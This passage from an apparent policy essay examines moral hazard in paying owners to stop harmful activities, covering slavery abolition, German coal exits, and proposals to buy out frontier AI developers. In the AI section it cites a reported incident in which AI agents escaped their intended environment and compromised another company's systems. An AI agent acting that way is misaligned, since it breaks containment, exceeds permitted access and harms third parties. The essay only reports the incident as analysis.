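The American rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 led creditors to expect more rescues. Hett and Schmidt used the relationship between the prices of firms' debt and shares to judge whether creditors still expected to bear losses. They found that this market discipline weakened after the rescue, especially for investment banks and large financial institutions, with no comparable change for firms outside finance. It almost vanished after Lehman Brothers failed later that year, presumably because governments then rescued or guaranteed so many other banks.

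## Evidence from payments made when the activity was banned

The factories, kidnappers and banks in the last section could all seek payment again. When a government pays owners and bans their business at the same time, they can't claim again for that business, at least on the government's own territory. Britain did this with slavery in 1833, and Germany began doing it with coal power in 2020. There is no sign that either payment drew newcomers into the same activity in the same country. But slave owners elsewhere learned what Britain had paid, and some used that precedent to delay abolition.

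### The British payment to slave owners

The Slavery Abolition Act became law in August 1833 and took effect in most colonies a year later. According to Anson and Bennett's *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43* (2022), it emancipated more than 800,000 people, and the £20 million in compensation for their owners was part of the compromise that helped to secure it. The people who had been enslaved received nothing. The government borrowed £15 million through a syndicate led by the financiers Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid the rest in government stock. It had never added so much to the national debt in peacetime.

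The money went to tens of thousands of slave-owners, according to The Independent. Historians at University College London found 96 Anglican clergymen among them, Church Times reported in *Clergy gained compensation equivalent to £46 million today, at abolition of slavery* (2020). Their project also found that up to 10 per cent of British elites had benefited directly from slave-ownership, according to a summary for REF, the official assessment of British university research. These ties to the elite help explain the political power that Trebilcock saw as a reason for paying the owners.

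Recipients soon sold the stock, and by 1844 they held almost none of the £3.4 million that Anson and Bennett traced. The government then had no leverage over them, but it had little need for any, because slavery in the colonies was now illegal regardless of what they did with the money.

The rules for dividing the fund also left little room for inflated claims. Under section 45 of the Act, reproduced in the Irish Statute Book's *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833*, commissioners worked out the average price of an enslaved person in each of nineteen colonies over the eight years to the end of 1830. They left out any sale if they suspected that special conditions had affected the price. They then multiplied the average by the number of people on the official register, and gave each colony a share in proportion:

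colony's share = £20 million × (people × average price) ÷ (total of people × average price for all nineteen colonies)

An owner could not increase his claim by arranging a sale at a high price in 1832. Because the total was fixed, one colony could gain only at the expense of the others. If a colony due a tenth of the fund, or £2 million, had overstated its average price by 10 per cent, it would have received about £2.18 million, but taxpayers would have paid no more. Owners also could not easily acquire more enslaved people to claim for, since Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807.

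The payment was about £21 per enslaved person in Barbados and £31 in Mauritius. Overall, it came to less than half the market value the commissioners calculated. Parliament was already debating slavery in the 1820s, so even the earlier prices may have reflected buyers' expectations of abolition or compensation.

When Britain abolished slavery, it compensated slave owners partly with forced labour. Only children under six became free at once. Everyone else could be made an "apprentice" for four to six years, working unpaid for their former owner for three quarters of the working week, according to King's Collections.

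Many abolitionists objected to paying owners at all. In the Act's preamble, Parliament promised compensation to the people "hitherto entitled to the Services of such Slaves" for losing "their Right to such Services" (Irish Statute Book). Abolitionists held that nobody could have had such a right. The American Anti-Slavery Society, founded a few months later, declared that paying planters would surrender the principle that one person cannot own another, and that any compensation should go to the enslaved. This objection is about who deserves payment, but it also bears on incentives, because a government that accepts one group's right to payment makes it easier for others to claim the same right.

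### Dutch owners who waited to be paid

Governments in the Americas and Europe ended slavery on very different terms over the next half-century. The figures in the table come from *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition* (Beauvois 2016), the introduction to a comparative history of these payments.

| Place and date of abolition | Payment to owners (£m) | Forced labour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
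| British colonies, 1834 | 20.0 | 4–6 years planned, 4 served |
| Danish colonies, 1847 | 0.2 | 12 years planned, 1 served |
| French colonies, 1848 | 5.0 | None |
| Washington, DC, 1862 | 0.2 | None |
| Dutch colonies, 1863 | 1.0 | 10 years in Suriname |
| Southern United States, 1865 | None | None |
| Brazil, 1871–88 | None | Children born during gradual abolition, up to age 21 |

The sequence alone does not show that the British payment influenced the others. Owners with political power and a legal claim to property might have demanded money anyway.

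The best evidence comes from the Netherlands. Lauret (2024), in *No Emancipation without Compensation*, studied sixteen petitions that owners and investors in Amsterdam sent to the king, ministers and parliament between 1833 and 1862. The petitioners first responded to the British Act by asking for 2,000 extra troops in Suriname, the main Dutch plantation colony, to prevent violence and escapes. By December 1841 they were questioning whether abolition was necessary and arguing that, if it was, the state should compensate them. Seven of the bankers and firms involved had already collected British compensation, about £140,000 in total.

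The expected cost then became a reason for delay. When France compensated its slave owners in 1848, Dutch ministers saw how expensive abolition would be and left it out of that year's constitutional reform. The minister for the colonies forbade Suriname's governor even to use the word "emancipation", because it would oblige the government to pay. Lauret's *Dutch Politics and Slavery in the Nineteenth Century* describes a deadlock that lasted until 1852, in which owners disputed the need for abolition for as long as the government refused to recognise their claim to compensation.

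Once ministers had accepted the principle of compensation, the owners asked for more. They argued that compensation should exceed the market price because the state was forcing them to give up their property. Insinger & Co, a firm that managed a large cotton plantation, objected to a plan that paid less for people who worked on cotton. It pointed out that cotton planters in the British colony of Demerara had received as much per person as sugar planters. British citizens who owned plantations in Suriname also petitioned to complain about the sum on offer.

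The Dutch parliament settled on 300 guilders for each enslaved person in Suriname, whatever crop they worked on. That was about £25 at the exchange rate Beauvois uses, almost the same as the British average, though this may be a coincidence. The payments came to about a third of the national budget.

Lauret concludes that owners could never have delayed abolition so effectively without the British precedent. This is strong evidence that they used the precedent, but weaker evidence of how much it prolonged the delay. Abolition may also have been delayed because the ministry focused mostly on the Dutch East Indies, ministers changed often, and the state's finances were poor in the 1840s. The owners also had arguments from Dutch law, including a new constitution that promised compensation for property taken in the public interest, so they might have held out for payment even if Britain had paid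 nothing.

The petitioners already had money invested in slavery, and they learned from Britain not to give it up without compensation. The precedent therefore added to the harm by prolonging slavery, but there is no evidence that anyone bought a plantation hoping to be compensated.

A rough calculation shows how much this delay could count against the British payment. Beauvois puts the number of people enslaved in the Dutch colonies at 61,200 in the early 1830s. If the precedent caused the entire 29-year gap between British and Dutch abolition, which is certainly an overestimate, it added about 1.8 million person-years of slavery. Britain's payment would still have reduced the total if it brought abolition forward by a little over two years for 800,000 people. If the precedent also caused all fourteen years of delay for the 214,100 people in the French colonies, the payment would have had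 to bring British abolition forward by about six years. Nobody knows how long Parliament would have taken to abolish slavery without paying.

### Owners who refused payment or never received it

In the United States, some slave owners turned compensation down. Congress freed the people enslaved in Washington, DC, in April 1862 and offered loyal owners up to $300 for each person. President Lincoln had already drafted a similar plan for Delaware, a slave state that had stayed in the Union, but it was narrowly defeated. Proposals in Maryland and Missouri failed the following year. Opponents in these states apparently expected slavery to survive. Owners in the defeated South received nothing in 1865, which gave slave owners elsewhere a precedent for abolition without compensation.

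By the end of the 1870s, abolitionists in Brazil were demanding an immediate end to slavery with no payment to owners. *The Abolition of Brazilian Slavery, 1864–1888* describes how their campaign became a mass movement and resistance to slavery grew, until the government lost control and granted unconditional abolition on 13 May 1888. Former owners still asked for compensation, and within six weeks a senator, the Baron of Cotegipe, introduced a bill to provide it. In November 1890 the finance minister, Rui Barbosa, rejected another proposal, which appears among the documents collected in *Rui Barbosa e a queima dos arquivos*. The title refers to the burning of the government's slavery records, which Barbosa ordered the next month. A common explanation is that he wanted to make future claims impossible.

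Brazil shows that a government can end slavery without paying owners, even after owners elsewhere have been paid. But it was the last country in the Americas to end slavery, more than fifty years after Britain. Its owners had also benefited from the labour of children born under the earlier gradual abolition law, which Beauvois counts as a form of compensation.

Owners who expect a ban without compensation can also change what they do beforehand. New York passed a gradual abolition law in 1799. About 5,000 fewer people were enslaved there in 1800 than natural growth since 1790 would suggest, partly because owners anticipated the law. Some may have freed people early. But an owner who sold someone to a state where slavery remained legal avoided the financial loss, and the person stayed enslaved. Refusing compensation can move or hasten a harm instead of preventing it, as when Kaplow's forest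 owner fells his trees before the government can protect them.

### What slave prices can reveal

The prices paid for enslaved people can be used to test whether owners expected compensation. If buyers expect to be fully compensated, the prospect of abolition should hardly affect prices. Prices should fall if buyers expect abolition without compensation, and they should fall most for young children, because most of the work that owners hoped to force from them was many years away.

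*Slave Prices from Succession and Bankruptcy Sales in Mauritius, 1825–1827* found that the premium for young children rose over those years. Owners may have thought abolition was a long way off, or that they would receive compensation when it came. The sales fell within the period Parliament later used to value claims, so if hopes of compensation raised prices, they may also have raised Mauritius's share of the £20 million.

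Calomiris and Pritchett (2016), in *Betting on Secession*, found similar evidence in New Orleans, where slave prices fell by about a third between their 1860 peak and August 1861. The fall was much the same for all ages and both sexes, so it did not reflect an expectation of abolition without compensation. Again, buyers may have expected either compensation or that slavery would continue. The second seems more likely, since Southern states had just left the Union to protect slavery.

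Neither study can show that expected payments supported slave prices, let alone that higher prices led to more slavery. Evidence on whether owners held out for payment is also thin outside the Netherlands. Beauvois knew of only six studies devoted to compensation for slave owners, all about Britain or France, and found that research had mostly dealt with how much governments paid, how, and to whom. No study seems to have measured how far the British example led French or Danish owners to hold out for payment.

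### Germany's coal exit

Germany's 2020 coal law set 2038 as the latest date for ending coal power and banned new coal plants, except those that already had a permit. One last plant, Datteln 4, had opened a few weeks before the law passed. Because of the ban, investors could no longer build a coal plant in Germany to claim the payments offered to existing owners.

The German government negotiated directly with the two main producers of lignite, a soft and highly polluting coal. It agreed to pay €2.6 billion to RWE in the west and €1.75 billion to LEAG in the east. The European Commission, which polices state subsidies to companies, opened an investigation in 2021. It doubted that the government needed to compensate the companies for profits so far in the future, and questioned the fuel and carbon prices used in the calculation.

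The dispute was about how much profit the plants would have earned without the ban. If rising carbon prices would have made a plant unprofitable by 2030, a payment for lost profits up to 2038 covers eight years of profits that the owner would never have earned. RWE later agreed to stop burning lignite in 2030 for the same €2.6 billion, and the Commission approved the payment in December 2023. LEAG's settlement handles the uncertainty by making €550 million depend on whether the early closures reduce the company's profits. The remaining €1.2 billion or so covers costs such as restoring mines and supporting workers.

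Owners of hard coal plants had to compete for compensation in auctions. Each owner named a price for closing, and the regulator favoured bids that would avoid the most carbon dioxide for each euro. In the first auction, in 2020, the regulator accepted bids covering about 4.8 gigawatts for a total of €317 million. The average was about €66,000 a megawatt, well below the maximum of €165,000. The maximum fell in later rounds, after which the law allowed the government to order closures without payment. Owners therefore had little reason to wait for a better offer, unlike the firms in the model of carbon-emitting industries described earlier.

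One of the winners was Moorburg, a plant in Hamburg that the Swedish company Vattenfall had opened only in 2015 and that had cost about €3 billion to build. The plant had a capacity of about 1,600 megawatts, so Vattenfall could have received at most €264 million for it under the auction's rules. That is less than a tenth of the construction cost, so no company would build such a plant just to be paid to close it.

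It is harder to tell how much pollution the payment prevented. Moorburg was struggling to make money, and an auction attracts the owners who have least to lose by closing, so some of the money may have gone to plants that would soon have closed anyway. That would make the scheme poor value, but it would be moral hazard only if the owners had kept unprofitable plants open in the hope of winning an auction.

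### What coal compensation costs elsewhere

Other governments have promised money to people who lose from the end of coal. Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues (2024), in *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out*, found 43 countries with dated pledges to stop using coal power and 24 with compensation policies. Planned government spending totaled about $209 billion, including $66 billion from Germany. The average was $37.50 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided, well within the range of recent European carbon prices.

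Most of this money does not go to power plant owners. Excluding international deals whose spending was still undecided, 65 per cent was for regional development, 23 per cent for coal companies and 6 per cent for workers. If a plant that emits five million tons a year closes ten years early, it avoids 50 million tons, which would bring about $1.9 billion in compensation at the average rate. A 23 per cent share for its owner would be about $430 million. A large plant usually costs much more than this to build, so the payment alone would not attract investors, but it could tempt those who already expected to nearly break even.

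National governments may have a stronger incentive to permit new plants. Indonesia and Vietnam have pledged to phase out coal in the 2040s, and other countries have promised money to help. Both have young plants and plan many more, and the compensation they expect for each gigawatt is comparable to or higher than the cost of a new plant. Compensation also tends to rise with avoided emissions, which Nacke and colleagues measure against a future in which each plant runs to the usual retirement age. Every new plant raises that baseline. Until it has agreed which plants count, a government that expects to be paid on this basis has less reason to refuse permits.

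Nacke and colleagues note that compensation could encourage or discourage new coal plants, depending on whether governments and companies expect to receive it or to pay for it, but they do not measure the effect. The effect could matter most in China and India, where similar compensation for closing coal plants fast enough to limit warming to 1.5°C would cost about $3.2 trillion. Neither country has pledged to end coal power, and China had more than 200 gigawatts of new capacity on the way.

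All the countries with large coal fleets and ambitious pledges had compensation policies. Nacke and colleagues take this as evidence that rapid closure requires compensation. However, governments that can afford to pay may find it easier to make ambitious pledges, and the comparison does not show what would have happened if these governments had offered less.

### Carrying the lesson to another industry

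A ban can stop people from repeating a harm in the country that pays, if the government enforces it, but owners abroad can still ask for the same terms, as the Dutch slave owners did, and owners in other industries can still conclude that they will be paid too. An oil company that sees a coal company like RWE paid can invest in a new oil field with more confidence that a future government will cover its losses.

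There is little evidence on how often this happens. The Dutch petitioners applied a lesson from another country, but from the same business. Trebilcock applies it more widely, using the payment of 1833 to argue for compensating the losers from many kinds of reform. But no study seems to have tested whether compensating one industry increases investment in another. Researchers could check whether the share prices of other polluting companies rise when a government announces a coal payment, although investors might also be reacting to news about energy prices.

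The risk depends on what owners in other industries think they would receive. Take the earlier example of a plant that costs $8 million to build and would earn $10 million, with a 30 per cent chance of a ban as soon as it is finished. If investors see a chance *q* of full compensation after a ban, they will build when

7 + 0.3 × 10*q* > 8, which means *q* > 1/3.

A precedent that raised their estimate of *q* from 20 to 40 per cent would therefore lead them to build a plant they would otherwise have rejected. If the payment they expected were instead a tenth of the construction cost, which is more than Moorburg could have received, the plant would be worth 7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = $7.24 million even if they were certain to be paid, and they would not build it.

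## Buying out AI developers

Paying frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI systems, to stop would cost a government far more than Britain paid in 1833 or Germany in 2020. The government would also be paying to end something that is still legal. People who want these companies to stop mainly fear that they will build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task, before anyone knows how to control it.

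Nobody appears to have published a detailed plan for buying out AI developers. People worried about AI have mentioned the idea in online discussions, usually in a sentence or two. Detailed plans for halting AI development rely on other means. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that would ban large training runs, restrict research and monitor AI chips. Countries that join would receive rewards such as security and access to AI infrastructure.

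### What the money would buy

Training is the computation that produces an AI model. A buyer could pay companies to stop training stronger models but let them keep selling the ones they have. It could instead buy the companies and close them, or pay key researchers to leave.

| What the payer buys | Who receives the money | Rough price | What could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt to training stronger models | The companies | The value of the models they give up | Sales of existing models |
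| The companies | Shareholders, including staff | $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI | Training by other developers |
| The departure of key staff | Researchers | $15 billion to $100 billion | Training by whoever replaces them |

At recent valuations, Anthropic and OpenAI would together cost about $3 trillion, about fourteen times what governments plan to spend on compensation for the end of coal. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026 and ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI had raised money earlier that month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A payer would also need to include Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, which have no market price of their own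 because they belong to larger companies.

These prices move quickly. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its shares and $2.01 trillion just before noon the same day. A government that agreed to pay market value would have to specify when to measure it.

Closing a company could cost more than buying its shares. Singh's *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?* puts Anthropic's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion. Its suppliers would still expect payment after it stopped earning anything. The payer could recover some of this by reselling the computing capacity, but the most likely customers would be other AI developers. Singh also notes that Anthropic's public investors have no control over it. A government therefore couldn't take control by buying shares on the stock exchange, and would need a new law or the agreement of the people who have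 control.

Paying a company to stop developing new models could cost much less than buying it, especially if every developer stopped at once. Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion. Its existing models would be worth $1 trillion if all its rivals also stopped, but only $200 billion if it stopped alone and its customers moved to newer models elsewhere. The company would then need $500 billion in compensation for a joint halt, or $1.3 trillion for halting alone.

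Buying companies one at a time has a similar problem. Suppose three developers are worth $1.5 trillion each, and when one closes, its customers divide evenly among the rest. Buying all three together costs $4.5 trillion. Buying them in turn costs $1.5 trillion, then $2.25 trillion, then $4.5 trillion, for a total of $8.25 trillion. Like the oil companies in the model of firms leaving a polluting market, owners who foresaw this would not want to sell first.

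### Paying researchers to leave

Paying individuals looks far cheaper. In a 2025 interview, David Luan, then head of Amazon's advanced AI lab, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites this estimate. Scher and colleagues think that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research. Paying 150 people $100 million each would cost $15 billion, and paying 10,000 people $10 million each would cost $100 billion.

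An early version of the idea appeared in 2022 in *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, a post on an online forum. It proposed giving the thousand most respected AI researchers $1 million each to spend three months on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Anyone who found a solution that specialists could not refute would receive another $100 million. The researchers could have returned to their old work afterward. They were expected to fail, and the hope was that failing would convince them and their colleagues that the problem was hard.

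The post warned that the plan could backfire by making more people want to be first to build human-level AI. This differs from moral hazard because these people would be responding to the attention, not the money. But the plan could also create moral hazard. The post suggested choosing researchers by their citation counts and whether they work at top laboratories, so an ambitious student who expected a second round of payments would have had a reason to go into the same work. One commenter predicted that the laboratories' managers would be furious, and another asked whether a large donor could simply buy some of the laboratories.

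Later writers treated staff as an obstacle to a pause. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that researchers might leave a company that stopped training models and take their knowledge to a competitor. It recommends offering them other projects or several years of paid leave. Commenters added that companies should give staff less of their pay in shares, which would lose value in a pause, and perhaps buy back the shares staff already hold. A research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), includes steering key researchers towards safer work in its list of neglected ways to control AI development, but leaves open how to do it.

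The main weakness of paying off staff is that companies can replace them. As one commenter on the post about pauses pointed out, expertise is scarce partly because few people have had access to large clusters of AI chips. Tens of thousands more could learn if companies wanted them, and AI systems may take over some of the research. If 2,000 new people qualified for payment each year and each expected $10 million, the scheme would cost another $20 billion a year for as long as it lasted. Some of them would have joined the field anyway to fill the vacancies, so only those who came for the payment would be evidence of moral hazard.

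### Rewarding people who raised the risk

The clearest published statement of the objection about AI was made in response to a different proposal. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting companies work under government safety rules to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. People and governments around the world could buy shares in the companies, and the host government would promise not to seize them or tax them at confiscatory rates.

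Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, objected that this would reward the founders and early investors of AI companies for making a catastrophe more likely. According to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, a summary of the debate, Bostrom replied that society does not currently tax people for increasing the risk of extinction, and that it might be bad to punish them financially afterwards for acting on the incentives that existed. He thought moral praise and blame were better suited to the purpose. His proposal would be compatible with higher taxes, but not with rates close to 100 per cent.

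Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, to avoid adding to the risk. The company is now worth 1,750 times as much, although early investors' stakes have grown by less because it has since issued many new shares. If a buyout protected the people who did invest, Dai would be in the same position as the investor who chose the cleaner plant expecting a ban.

Bostrom's reply is a stronger argument against confiscation than for a buyout. He wants investors to keep what they own, but his proposal would still let the host government halt development of more advanced models until they met safety standards, and owners would bear that loss. A buyout would compensate them for it. His appeal to the existing rules also faces Kaplow's objection that arguments from reliance are circular.

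Refusing a buyout would not take back what early investors have gained, because they can already sell their shares, and a buyout at market value would pay them no more than a sale would. Dai's objection counts against a buyout mainly when the alternative is a ban without compensation.

### What a government would have to pay for

In the United States, the answer depends on whether the government takes property or restricts its use. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the largest AI companies pay a one-time 50 per cent tax in stock. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026, *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*). At November's valuations, half of Anthropic and OpenAI would be worth about $1.5 trillion.

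In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argued that the plan would violate the Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes. He wrote that calling the transfer a tax would not make it constitutional, because otherwise the government could take anyone's house as a tax payable in land-use rights. Taking only half would not help either, he argued, because the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. Sanders justified his plan by saying that AI companies trained their models on humanity's collective knowledge. Somin answered that almost every product draws on what others discovered.

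Somin also accepted that AI poses some risks, and preferred restrictions on dangerous uses over government ownership. A ban on training stronger models would be such a restriction, although far broader than he had in mind, and the law on it is less clear. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) sets out the tests that courts apply. A rule counts as a taking if it removes all economically beneficial use of a property. If it does not, courts consider how much value the owner loses, whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations the owner relied on when investing, and whether it resembles an outright seizure.

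Musser was writing about rules that force companies to disclose trade secrets, but courts might apply the same tests to a halt. A company that can still sell its existing models has not lost all use of its property. Its expectations are also open to question, because investors who heard AI leaders' warnings could hardly be surprised by a restriction. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in 2015, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Courts also sometimes let governments take property without compensation in an emergency, and allow states more freedom when they protect public health.

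An order to delete or publish existing models would be riskier for the government. The Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in 1984, and AI companies depend on trade secrecy to protect their models. One appeals court struck down a law that made tobacco companies reveal their ingredients, although its two majority judges disagreed about why. One thought disclosure destroyed the secret's entire value, while the other thought the rule about total loss applied only to land.

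So a government would probably have to pay to take over the companies, but may not have to pay to stop them from training stronger models. If it doesn't have to, compensating them for a halt would be a political choice. The warnings made a ban foreseeable, which both weakens the companies' legal claim and strengthens the moral hazard objection.

Buying AI companies would not by itself end their work. President Trump has suggested that the public might receive "pieces" of AI companies, and his administration already has stakes in more than twenty firms in various industries. Huddleston and DeHaven, who oppose both his approach and Sanders's, warn that a government that owns shares in a company may hesitate to enforce rules that would lower its value. A government that bought AI companies to close them would stand to lose trillions of dollars if it went through with the closures.

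### Founding a company in order to sell it

The prospect of a buyout could attract people who would not otherwise develop AI. Suppose that a new company needs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of becoming worth $15 billion. Otherwise it will be worth nothing. Investors can expect an average return of $750 million, less than they would put in, so they refuse. By the same arithmetic as for the polluting plant, they will invest if they think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the government will buy the company for $2 billion before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

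A payer could avoid this by offering only the $750 million the company is worth without a buyout. But a young company is usually valued by the price its latest investors paid, and they may have paid more because they hoped for a buyout.

Buyouts may draw in few new developers as long as entry is expensive. Scher and colleagues put the cost of sixteen leading AI chips at about $500,000 in 2025, and a frontier developer needs thousands of chips. At that price, ten thousand would cost over $300 million, before electricity and staff. Investors who can raise that much already have a strong reason to enter, since success could make them very rich and a larger company may buy them out if they fall short. A government offer adds little to that incentive unless it is both generous and likely.

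Somin observes that new AI firms enter the market regularly, though selling AI products is much easier than training a frontier model. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware in the long run. Far more people could then build something a government would pay to stop, which would make the moral hazard objection much stronger. Waiting therefore makes a buyout more vulnerable to new developers, unless a government first finds a way to exclude them.

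In one version of Bostrom's proposal, a single officially favoured company, rather than a government, could buy up its competitors. This would give investors a reason to found competitors in the hope of being bought out, as newcomers do in Rasmusen's model of a monopoly. Bostrom proposes that governments hinder those competitors, for example by restricting their access to chips, which would lower the price they could demand.

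New companies might also appear because the old ones had closed. Customers would still want AI, and the researchers who sold their shares would have the skills and money to start again. OpenAI's founders were worried about Google, and people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic. A buyout could fail in this way without any moral hazard, as with the factories that opened to supply a closed factory's customers.

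*A frontier AI company should shut down* partly answers the worry about replacement by arguing that governments would take the danger more seriously if a leading company closed because it thought its product might kill everyone. But the company in that essay is not paid to close. If its owners had received a trillion dollars for closing, the closure would be much weaker evidence that they were afraid.

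### Racing for a higher price

Existing developers could speed up in anticipation of a buyout if they thought a stronger position would earn them more. They already have powerful reasons to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models why competing laboratories develop AI faster than they would under a common rule. Part of the difference arises because laboratories are impatient and each counts only its own share of a danger that everyone bears. The rest comes from the contest to win the prize. If one laboratory slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow down only part of the way.

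The effect of a buyout on this race depends on its terms. Suppose that a month's delay would cost a laboratory $20 billion, because a rival might get ahead, and that there is a 50% chance of a buyout before the race ends. If a buyout paid every laboratory the same fixed sum, a lead would be worth nothing when one happened, so the expected cost of delay would fall to $10 billion. If it paid each laboratory its market value, the expected cost would stay at $20 billion. If it also paid the leader a premium that raised the cost of a month's delay to $30 billion in the event of a buyout, the expected cost would rise to $25 billion.

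| Terms of the buyout | Expected cost of a month's delay ($bn) |
|---|---|
| No buyout possible | 20 |
| Same payment to every laboratory | 10 |
| Market value | 20 |
| Market value plus a premium for the leader | 25 |

A laboratory that valued waiting at $10 billion would refuse to wait under the last two sets of terms, just as it would without a buyout. The premium changes the decision only for a laboratory that values waiting at between $20 billion and $25 billion. Moral hazard among incumbents therefore depends on how many of them are close to deciding to wait. The effect would be largest if a government offered more for more dangerous systems, because it would be rewarding laboratories for developing them.

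Some developers may be close to that point. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier work that year after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. A developer that expected a payment based on its lead would have less reason to pause. The harm might then be that companies forgo safety measures, which would be much harder to detect than a burst of new training.

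The promise of compensation could also make it cheaper for AI developers to raise money. If investors saw a 20 per cent chance of an uncompensated ban that would destroy half of Anthropic's value, they would discount its shares by 10 per cent. At that discount, a company priced at $1.75 trillion would be worth about $1.94 trillion without the risk. A credible promise to compensate owners in full would therefore add roughly $190 billion to Anthropic's price. Anthropic could then raise more money for each share it sold and spend it on training, even if the government never paid any compensation.

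Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, suggest buying the companies after investors have lost confidence in them, when they would be cheaper and there would be less future profit to pay for. However, if investors expected the government to pay more than the shares were then worth, they, like the creditors of Bear Stearns, would have less to fear from a collapse.

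### Rivals abroad

Foreign developers would keep working unless a buyout included them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If $3 trillion bought six months, each month would cost $500 billion, and buying out the other American developers would add to that. An agreement that covered the United States and China but wasn't enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years.

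This is a strong reason not to buy out American companies alone, but it isn't moral hazard, because the Chinese companies would be developing AI anyway. Moral hazard would arise if foreign governments expanded their programmes in the hope of payment, or refused to restrain their companies until they received the same terms. Dutch slave owners held out for the same terms after Britain paid its own slave owners. A government has less reason than a private owner to want money, but it could ask for trade concessions or access to chips instead.

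American officials already treat foreign competition as a reason not to stop. Axios reported the Treasury's response to calls for a slower pace: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Paying American companies would not address this concern. An agreement between governments might, possibly without a payment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest. A state that feared losing control of AI would gain from a joint halt even if nobody paid it.

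A state that thought AI posed little danger would want compensation for giving up its benefits. The state's opponents would find it hard to tell whether it believed this or was playing down the danger to get a better offer. Paying only the sceptics would also give other governments a reason to play down the danger.

### The next dangerous technology

A buyout of AI developers would be the largest payment of its kind in history, and investors in other fields would hear about it. The investors most likely to respond would be those backing technologies that are both dangerous and commercially promising. A laboratory that makes a deadly virus but has no customers has no market value, so it would gain nothing from a precedent of paying market value. It would have an incentive only if it expected a payment based on the harm it could do, which is much closer to extortion.

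Governments are most likely to ban a commercial technology if it succeeds, because few would ban one that does not work. An early investor who fears a ban without compensation will therefore expect to gain less from success, and may decide not to invest. A precedent of full compensation would remove that deterrent, as it would for the plant that faced a possible ban. Dai's objection seems strongest here, because it concerns people who have not yet invested.

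Buyouts weaken deterrence only if investors would otherwise have considered the risk of a ban. Early backers of a new technology often don't know whether it will work, let alone whether a government will ban it ten years later. The AI industry may have changed this for later technologies by making the fear of a ban familiar.

### Why developers build AI

No evidence suggests that anyone founded a frontier developer to collect a payment for closing it. These companies were already raising money from investors and selling to customers when buyouts had only been mentioned in passing on a forum, so they are genuine incumbents by the baseline test.

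The founders of AI companies often gave safety as a reason for starting them. Schneier and Sanders point out that the people who formed OpenAI and then Anthropic feared what unrestrained companies such as Google would do with AI, but argue that market incentives later captured both new companies. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has said he joined the AI race because he believed it would happen without him. They think leaders who worry about catastrophe face a collective action problem, in which each would prefer that everyone stopped but gains nothing by stopping alone.

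Events in 2026 support this view. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these workers had already asked the American government to help prepare a slowdown. A chief executive risks little by calling for a rule that would also bind his rivals, so these executives' statements are weak evidence that any of them would give up much money. The workers' request is somewhat better evidence, because many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could devalue.

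The financial motive is strongest among investors and suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and argue that the people who financed this expansion will not let the companies slow down. The model of the race cannot show how much profit matters, because it leaves out income from customers to isolate the incentive to develop faster.

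People who build AI because they believe a worse company would otherwise do so probably did not start in order to be paid to stop, and the prospect of payment is unlikely to attract others like them. But payment would not remove their reason for building it. If they sold one company while rivals continued, many would probably start or join another. They might accept a much lower price if they were promised that everyone would stop.

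Investors are easier to buy out because they mostly want a return, but that also makes them the most likely to respond to the precedent a buyout sets. The moral hazard objection therefore applies mainly to payments to investors, and much less to terms offered to founders and researchers.

### Refusing the companies

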